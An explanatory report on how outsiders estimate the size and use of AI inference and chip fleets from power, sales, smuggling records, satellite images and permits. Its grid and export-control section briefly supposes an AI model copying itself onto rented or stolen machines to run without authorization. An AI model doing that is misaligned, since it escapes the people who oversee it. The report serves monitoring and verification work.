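# Observable signatures of large-scale AI inference deployments

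## What a large inference deployment consists of, and who can observe it

An AI inference deployment is a collection of computers that run trained AI models for users. During inference, a person or a program sends in text or an image, and the computers calculate a reply. Training is the earlier computation that sets or adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The chips for both sit in data centers. A large data center takes land, cooling equipment, and a lot of electricity and money, all of which leave traces that people outside the company can find, such as a building permit, a row of fans in a satellite photograph or a line in an annual report.

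Most of the traces show how much computing a site could do. It is harder to determine how much it actually does, and for whom, because of how the equipment turns electricity into replies.

### One request, from the keyboard to the cooling tower

When someone types a 75-word question into a chatbot, software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that 75 English words make about 100 tokens. The request then goes to a server in a data center. The server holds a copy of the model in the memory of its accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The accelerators process the whole question at once, then generate the answer one token at a time. They handle many people's requests together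 in a batch, because serving one person at a time would waste most of a chip's capacity.

Vercellino and colleagues, at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, measured the power draw of inference servers. Each server holds four Nvidia H100 accelerators, which draw up to 700 watts each, and two ordinary processors, which draw up to 360 watts each, for a maximum of about 3.5 kilowatts. An idle server still draws about 420 watts. When they ran Llama-3 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, the draw rose with the rate of requests and levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests a second. The number of tokens produced per second kept rising well beyond that request rate, so servers drawing the same power may be producing quite different amounts of text.

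Servers are mounted in racks, usually eight to twelve per rack for this class of hardware, and the racks share halls with network switches and storage. The electricity this equipment draws is the site's IT power. Practically all of it ends up as heat, so the facility also runs chillers, pumps and fans or cooling towers, and it loses some power in transformers and backup systems. Total facility electricity divided by IT electricity gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility uses 0.2 watts of overhead for every watt of IT power.

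Ordinary PUE is an average over some period. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its public database of AI data centers, instead uses peak PUE, the ratio at full load, which tends to be a little higher because hot days need more cooling. Google's average PUE across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

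### From accelerators to megawatts

Sites use different chips, so observers convert their computing capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI adds up the theoretical peak speed of a site's accelerators in 8-bit arithmetic and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure for one H100. The group chose 8-bit arithmetic with training in mind and notes that inference more often uses 4-bit formats. The unit also leaves out memory, which heavily affects inference speed. It is an adequate measure of a site's size, but these limits make it a less reliable guide to output.

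Installed capacity is what a site could do, or draw, at full use. Two formulas connect the chips to the megawatts:

- IT power = number of accelerators × power per accelerator × server overhead × IT overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server. IT overhead covers the switches and management machines outside them. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses factors of 1.53 for server overhead and 1.14 for IT overhead. Multiplying these by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 2.44, so about 41% of the electricity entering the site at peak reaches the accelerators. For the older H100 servers, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives a single factor of 1.82 for converting chip power to complete system power.

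Ten thousand H100s need 12.7 megawatts of IT power (10,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 1.82). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce international AI agreements, puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. The two figures are compatible because newer chips do more computing per watt. The largest sites in Epoch AI's database have 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, or 8 to 13 megawatts per 10,000, so 10 megawatts is a reasonable round figure. Including cooling and losses, a facility with that much IT power needs 12 to 14 megawatts in total.

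### From megawatts to tokens

Getting from there to output takes two more quantities. One is utilization, the share of installed capacity that is doing work over a period. The other is the speed of each accelerator:

- Tokens per second = (IT power ÷ IT power per accelerator) × tokens per second per accelerator × utilization

Published speeds mostly come from MLPerf, a set of benchmark tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, to which chipmakers and their partners submit their own results. In September 2025 NVIDIA reported 556 tokens per second for one H200, an H100 with more memory, running the large open model DeepSeek-R1 under "server" conditions, in which requests arrive irregularly and need prompt replies. It reported 1,253 tokens per second with all the work queued up in advance. MLCommons had not verified either number. At the server speed, a site with 10,000 H200s produces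 5.6 million tokens per second at full use. Epoch AI says that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. If chip utilization is also 60%, the site produces 3.3 million tokens per second, or about 290 billion a day.

The same calculation gives a very different result with figures from a year later. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 56,121 tokens per second for a server with eight B200 accelerators, on the same model and again under server conditions. That is about 7,000 per chip. A B200 counts as somewhat over two H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent generates around 3,000 tokens per second, and 10,000 of them at 60% utilization would generate roughly 1.5 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google's *Q4 earnings call* remarks put customers' direct use of its models at over 10 billion tokens a minute, or 14 trillion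 a day, though that count probably includes input as well as output tokens.

Better chips account for some of this fivefold gap, and software accounts for a good deal of it. NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that one of its rack systems delivered up to 2.7 times as many tokens on a DeepSeek-R1 test as it had six months before, with the same hardware and power, so satellite images would not have shown the change. Energy per token also depends on the kind of work. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), lengthening a small model's answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules. An observer who knows a site's power exactly can still be wrong about its token output by a factor of five or ten, and uncertainty about utilization adds to that error.

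Power does not change in proportion to utilization. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1-megawatt inference site with 284 of their servers, using request patterns that Microsoft published from its Azure cloud. They define utilization as the share of servers that are busy.

| Average utilization | Mean power draw | Requests received per day | Requests the site could not serve in time |
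|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 MW | 0.30 billion | none |
| 40% | 0.39 MW | 0.60 billion | none |
| 60% | 0.53 MW | 0.93 billion | about 3% |
| 80% | 0.66 MW | 1.42 billion | about 15% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of requests served grows about fourfold while power draw grows two and a half times, partly because idle servers still draw power. Even with every server busy, the site never drew more than 0.80 megawatts, because servers rarely reach their rated maximum power. The last column also gives a reason to expect spare capacity. An inference provider, the company that runs the accelerators, cannot make users queue for hours as a training cluster can, so Vercellino and colleagues expect inference sites to run at lower average utilization. These are simulated numbers for one model on one kind of server, and real sites will differ.

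### Three different things to ask about a site

An outside observer is anyone without the provider's internal records. They may want to know whether a site exists, how large it is, or what it is running and for whom. These questions are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

Whether outsiders know a site exists depends largely on its size and on whether anybody has mentioned it publicly. Epoch AI's well-resourced public effort to find sites starts from company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and uses satellite images to search when only an approximate location is known. Epoch AI estimates that its database, which consists mostly of large sites, covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

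Capacity signals are most useful for estimating a deployment's size. Cooling equipment, backup generators, chip purchases and grid contracts all grow with the operator's planned load, so each allows an estimate of installed capacity.

Capacity signals cannot show what a site runs or for whom. The same accelerators can train a model, run experiments or serve customers, and Epoch AI says the sites in its database may do all of these. An idle site also has the same building and cooling equipment as a busy one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* reports that many systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a site's address does not identify its users. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave the user unknown, since AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon on terms that are often secret.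 Capacity does limit the size of the workload, so a 10-megawatt site cannot be serving one that needs 100 megawatts. Identifying the workload or the user takes evidence of use, such as the pattern of power draw over time or a cloud company's billing records.

### Who can look, and with what powers

Journalists, researchers and other members of the public cannot compel operators to disclose information. They rely on commercial satellite images, company statements and, in the United States, many publicly available permits. Air-quality permits are especially useful because backup diesel generators need them, and the applications often give the number and size of the generators. How much of this is online varies by local government, and even more by country.

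An operator has to apply to the utility for a large new connection, and the utility then meters the power it delivers. The utility generally has no right to know what the operator computes. Its meter also doesn't measure behind-the-meter generation, which is power that the operator produces on its own site.

National regulators can demand reports or send inspectors only if a law gives them that power, and usually only within their own borders.

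The cloud provider observes the deployment and is itself observed by others. It knows who rents its accelerators, how many and for how long, which is much of what other observers lack. Contracts and privacy law limit how far it may inspect the customer's computation. Colocation operators, which lease out only space, power and cooling, know less. Vercellino and colleagues note that they often have little view of usage at the rack or server level.

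A foreign state has no legal authority over the site, so its options depend on which methods need permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can observe without anyone's consent, aircraft need access to the airspace, and monitoring electricity consumption requires the utility's cooperation. A treaty body would have whatever powers its members granted. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include resident inspectors, challenge inspections and registries of chip locations. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal and sovereignty problems may limit monitoring before technical constraints do.

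These observers want different things. Grid operators have to build lines and power plants years ahead for a load that already took 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. They also worry about sudden changes. In 2024, after a fault on a power line in Virginia, 1.5 gigawatts of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds. Export-control officials want to know whether restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. States that limit AI development by agreement would need to check that no party keeps undeclared data centers. A newer motive is to detect AI systems that run without authorization, such as a model that has copied itself onto rented or stolen machines. Such a system would be running inference and using capacity that somebody pays for.

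### Why inference does not need one big site

Large training runs are synchronous. Each accelerator processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results and update the model before any can start the next step. One slow link delays every accelerator, so operators place them close together and connect them with very fast links. In a benchmark described on NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, 8,192 accelerators trained a model in a single job.

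Inference has no such step. One person's answer does not depend on another's, so a provider with more users can run more copies of the model. In the simulated site above, each copy of Llama-3 70B ran on one four-accelerator server and needed nothing from the other servers. MLPerf results for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, also show no gain in throughput per chip from joining more chips together. With the work queued in advance, a single eight-chip B200 server generated 7,364 tokens per second per chip, and a system of 288 chips from the same family generated 7,261.

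The need for fast replies limits how finely inference can be divided. In NVIDIA's results for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, an eight-chip server does nearly as well per chip as a 72-chip rack when replies can take up to 12 seconds (14.5 queries per second against 16.8). When the limit tightens to 1.5 seconds, the server handles only about a third as many queries per chip as the rack. The natural unit for fast answers from a large model is therefore a rack of 72 accelerators, which is less than 1% of the chips in that 8,192-chip training job.

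A provider with 10,000 H100-equivalents can run them as one 10-megawatt site, as ten 1-megawatt sites in ten cities, or as a hundred 100-kilowatt sites, each of which would fit in a 12-meter container according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The sites need ordinary network connections to their users and hardly any to each other. Some providers have commercial reasons to spread out to some extent. Vercellino and colleagues observe that inference facilities are commonly located near users in urban areas to keep delays short, and that the power available there limits their size. Spreading out has drawbacks, since every site needs its own copy of the model and small sites cannot share spare capacity as easily. Training may eventually be spread out too. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training, which works with much slower links between machines, among the developments that would make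 this possible.

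## Counting accelerators from production, shipments and ownership

Very few factories make advanced accelerators. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a logic chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the EUV machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten list these bottlenecks and conclude that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

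This concentration makes shipments the most complete signal that outsiders have. Shipment counts include chips in data centers that outsiders have not found. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gathered public data on more than 500 systems and compared their combined performance with estimates of chip production and sales. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of existing capacity.

### From components to chips

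Epoch AI has built the most detailed public version of the count, part of which tracks components. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes its estimates of how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging goes to the leading chip designers. Epoch AI estimates the total supply of logic from TSMC's revenue for each process generation, packaging by interpolating between reported figures for monthly CoWoS capacity, and memory from suppliers' disclosures and estimates of market size and share. To estimate each designer's use, it takes the number of chips sold, shifts the dates back to allow for manufacturing time, and calculates how many components those chips required.

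This comparison can check the sales figures but can't replace them, because its demand side is calculated from them. A sales estimate that required more packaging than TSMC could supply would have to be wrong. A large secret line of accelerators would also leave some of the memory or packaging supply unaccounted for, but an observer could notice the gap only if it exceeded the errors in the supply estimates.

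### From revenue to chips

The main count starts with money:

- Units of a chip = revenue from accelerators × that chip's share of the revenue ÷ its average price

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports quarterly "Compute" revenue, which covers accelerators and servers but excludes most networking equipment. According to Epoch AI, this revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Software and cloud services make up an estimated 1 to 5% of Compute revenue. Nvidia does not consistently publish sales by model, so Epoch AI splits the total using remarks from the company's earnings calls.

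In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, then its newest chip generation. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip in the common GB200 systems sold for $33,000 to $42,000 on average, so Nvidia shipped roughly 260,000 to 330,000 of them. Each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, for a total of roughly 650,000 to 830,000.

Price is the least certain term. In 2024 analysts quoted prices from $20,000 to $40,000 for an H100, some possibly for the chip alone and others for its share of a complete server. Nvidia also sells some complete servers itself, so part of its Compute revenue pays for other components. If the true price is 20% lower than the assumed one, the estimated number of chips is a fifth too low.

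Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, both excluding China. Epoch AI halves the Blackwell figure to 3 million because Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch's own model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, slightly more than Huang's total, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% below the halved figure.

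### Chips that their designers keep

Google rents out its TPUs and uses them itself, but until 2026 it did not sell them to outside customers. With no TPU sales revenue to work from, Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2024 and said that custom accelerators made up roughly 65 to 70% of its AI semiconductor business. That is $8 to 8.5 billion, and subtracting Meta's $987 million of spending with Broadcom leaves about $7 to 7.5 billion from Google.

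The price Google pays Broadcom for a TPU can be estimated as C ÷ (1 − m), where C is the manufacturing cost and m is Broadcom's gross margin. For the seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI estimates a manufacturing cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a median price of $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

Amazon's Trainium chips were even harder to count. Epoch AI first estimated their number from two large data centers, using assumptions about what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. The estimate was about 1.8 times too high compared with a figure Amazon later disclosed. The table lists the checks and disagreements that show how far off each count might be.

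| Chips | How analysts estimate them | Check or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Revenue divided by price | 4.3 million estimated, 4 million disclosed |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Revenue divided by price | 2.54 million estimated, 3 million disclosed |
| Google TPU | Broadcom's revenue and parts costs | A January 2026 revision raised computing capacity by 36% and units by 5% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Originally, the size of two sites | 2.5 million estimated, 1.4 million disclosed |
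| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | Third-party analysts | From 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis) |

The TPU revision in Epoch AI's changelog shows that a chip count can miss changes in computing capacity. The number of chips hardly changed, but Epoch AI decided that Google had switched sooner to newer models, which do far more computing. Epoch AI leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, saying that the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

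The wide range of estimates for Huawei matters most to someone looking for undeclared capacity in China, but it has little effect on the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

### The total stock

In total, chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips then take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running. If the delay averages one quarter, about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, which is the better figure for estimating how much inference the world could have done then.

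Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock grows at about the same pace, so if the trend held, the 20 million had become around 40 million by the end of September 2026. Recent shipments fit this extrapolation. Broadcom delivered TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

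Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals, with upper bounds mostly about twice the lower bounds. Its totals do not subtract retired chips. This has a limited effect, because only about 6% of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year is more than three years old. Resale of used chips does not change the total, but it can make ownership records out of date.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

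Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data to ask how much could be hidden. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which they call chips, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to "other" owners. The difference between chips and H100-equivalents is large. For example, the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Huang counted amount to about 11.5 million H100-equivalents.

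Epoch AI describes the "other" category as everyone who is not a major cloud company, a leading AI developer or a Chinese buyer, so it does not represent missing hardware. Its most important members are probably the neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing. The largest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. The largest known sites use 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, CoreWeave alone would hold about 650,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. National laboratories, ordinary businesses and government-backed projects account for more. Most of these owners are not secret, and further research could presumably identify many of them.

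A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include the country where a chip is located, and its database of sites covers less than half of the world's capacity. The Chinese total combines all buyers in mainland China. If a Chinese ministry or one of the large American companies ran an undeclared site, its chips would probably not be in the "other" category.

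### How large a hidden fleet could be

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. For inference, it is better to apply the limit to a whole fleet, because the machines don't have to be in one place. The table converts this limit and two more cautious ones to electricity demand, at 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

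| What might be hidden (end of 2025) | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips left after further tracing | about 1 million | 0.8 to 1.3 GW |
| Everything in "other" | 3.36 million | 2.7 to 4.4 GW |
| "Other" and China together | 4.48 million | 3.6 to 5.8 GW |

Cooling and electrical losses would add 20 to 40% to the power. A fleet of a million accelerators could occupy a single site or a hundred sites of about 10 megawatts each.

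The first row is uncertain because it is the difference between two large estimates, whose errors are about as large as the difference itself. Epoch AI counted 460,000 fewer Blackwell chips than Huang did, a gap of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, although a surplus of Hoppers made up some of it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "other", which had inflated that category by around a million. The count is therefore strong evidence against a secret fleet of ten million, but it cannot exclude a fleet of one million or show that one exists.

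All three limits are also based on the end-2025 stock. If the unaccounted share has stayed the same while the stock doubled, the limits have doubled too.

### Smuggled chips

The count includes each chip when its maker first sells it, so smuggling doesn't change the total but assigns the chip to the wrong owner. The best-documented case is the flow of restricted Nvidia chips into China, which the United States has limited since October 2022.

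Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, around 80,000 chips, through a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, though it also alleges that most of the front company's servers went there.
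- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

To estimate the total number of smuggled chips, Epoch AI has to guess how many go undetected. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it allows for anything from 10 to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A separate calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, based on reporters' interviews with sellers, and gives 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The rough agreement between the methods is encouraging,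 but the top of each one's range is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the ranges were very likely to overlap anyway.

At the median estimate, smuggled chips would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. An estimate for one country therefore depends heavily on what the analyst includes. Official purchases and domestic production give China around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and smuggling raises this to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, partly because it includes chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent and use over the internet, which is generally legal under US rules.

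Smaller purchases show up in Chinese procurement contracts. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large orders that covered many other products. The contracts are good evidence that institutions buy restricted chips this way, but 56 chips add very little to a count of millions.

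### Customs records and location checks

Customs records could in principle show where the chips went. Epoch AI has used them to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. But customs product codes have no category for AI accelerators. According to World Trade Atlas, the codes cover processors, memory and computer assemblies in general, so the trade figures cannot separate accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

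Comparing both countries' records of the same trade partly solves this problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. If the missing $3.2 billion were all Nvidia servers at around $40,000 per chip, it would represent about 80,000 chips. But customs offices also classify and date shipments differently, and the records do not show what the shipments contained.

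A chip maker can check in person where its chips are. An inventory by Nvidia revealed the Megaspeed shortfall, but an inspection shows only where the servers are on that day. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still lists the order among those that smugglers diverted and resold.

Location verification would make such checks continuous. A server at a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A fast reply could confirm that a chip in Malaysia is still in or near Malaysia, but a slow one proves little, since a poor connection also causes delay.

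Several policy proposals would give officials this kind of information. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, drafts an addition to US export regulations that would create a notification requirement for AI chips. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest rule, a ban on any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. New chips would be easier to track, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory. For the millions already sold, the proposal relies on intelligence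 work, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers.

### Owners, renters and uses

Even a perfect registry would show only how many accelerators exist, who owns them and where they are. Epoch AI attributes rented capacity to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, as renters, barely appear in its list of owners.

Epoch AI needs a different starting point to estimate what chips renters have. *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that for OpenAI, Epoch AI starts with the megawatts the company added each year and converts them to chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 100 megawatts would correspond to 40,000 of each. Assuming Nvidia's average mix is reasonable for a very large customer but could be badly wrong for a small one.

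Sales records do not separate training from inference either. Epoch AI describes several TPU models as optimized for inference and others as focused on training, but these labels reflect which job a chip does at the lowest cost, and an owner can use it for the other. Counts in H100-equivalents also understate the growth in inference capacity. Epoch AI's newer index accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold.

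## Measuring a known data center from images and permits

The equipment that removes heat from a data center's accelerators usually stands outdoors, so an observer who knows the address can estimate how much computing the building holds. Epoch AI publishes a detailed account of its method. Its researchers locate the site, date the construction, identify and measure the cooling equipment, convert those measurements to IT power, and infer the chips from that. They check their work against permits and company statements along the way.

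### Recognizing and dating the buildings

From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for a combination of rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Operators in China and in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates often put the substation indoors.

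Knowing how a company builds its data centers helps identify them. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to tell when land was cleared and when a roof went up. Counting equipment requires sharper commercial images. The Federation of American Scientists says most features require 50 centimeters per pixel, and the small fans on some cooling units require about 30. One recent image at that quality can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts buy few. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its entry on a Google site in Nebraska, lists five high-resolution images for a project where land clearing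 began in November 2021.

With so few images, estimating an opening date depends partly on a rule of thumb. Epoch AI counted the first Omaha building as operational in April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the outdoor equipment had looked finished for five.

Even rough dates can correct a company's announcements. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists concludes that the claim could not have been accurate unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April announcement it moved the first phase to December 2026, a much more plausible date given the images.

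### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above: its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it covers. A formula fitted to those specifications converts the measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The next step is:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

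Estimating IT power from cooling capacity requires dividing by an overhead factor, because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity falls between IT power and total facility power, so this factor is between 1 and the peak PUE.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives these towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 per fan. A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts), less than 1% above the model's figure.

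This is good evidence that fan size predicts the towers' rated capacity, but weaker evidence about the power of the computers inside. Epoch AI credits each building at the Omaha site with 79 megawatts of IT power. The formula would give at least 175 megawatts, more than twice as much, if overhead is no higher than Google's assumed peak PUE of 1.2. Neither the Omaha entry nor the description of the method explains the difference. Google may keep some towers in reserve, or some may serve more than one building.

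The general error is smaller than that. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from a chip count, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 100 megawatts would usually mean between 71 and 140. It adjusted the model after comparing it with those reference cases, so errors at new sites are probably somewhat larger than the 77% to 118% range suggests.

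Misidentifying the equipment causes much bigger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which need a different formula.

Some data centers have little visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. New cooling systems may also make counting harder. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes Galaxy, a campus planned for 800 megawatts of IT power that has no central chillers, the large machines that cool water for a whole site. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive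 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share a single water loop. The site still has to release its heat, but an analyst would need to work out which equipment does this before counting anything.

### What the permits add

Images show what a company has built so far, while its permit applications also describe what it plans to build. Applications may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The air-quality permit covers gas turbines and backup diesel generators. Operators often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' combined capacity gives a second estimate of the site's size. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

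Building permits can tie a project to an exact address and show which parts the local authority has approved. Water permits matter mostly at sites that cool by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that removed 100 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone would use about 3,600 tonnes of water a day, nearly a million US gallons. The permitted water volume therefore gives a rough upper limit on evaporative cooling, but it is little help in measuring a site that relies on air. Where the law requires an environmental review of the whole project, the developer has to describe the eventual land use, power supply and water demand together, so the review is more useful for estimating final size than current capacity.

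Local governments hold other useful records, such as tax agreements. Epoch AI cites one for the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

Plans can change after a developer files permits, though. Construction of the second phase at Fairwater paused in January 2025, which an observer could see in satellite images but not in the original permits.

The reverse happened at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12. An estimate of on-site power based on the permit would have left out more than half of the turbines.

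Estimates for the same site can be compared with disclosed figures. The local utility had marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one on a satellite image. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the planned one, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and in May 2025 the utility gave the same figure for the additional supply. The Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. xAI has said the site holds 200,000 GPUs. If all of them were H100s, they would need about 255 megawatts of IT power, which fits the published capacity reasonably well. The cooling estimate gave roughly the right size for the site, but its range was too wide to distinguish 150,000 H100s from 300,000.

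Combining sources narrows the range considerably. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips in Omaha

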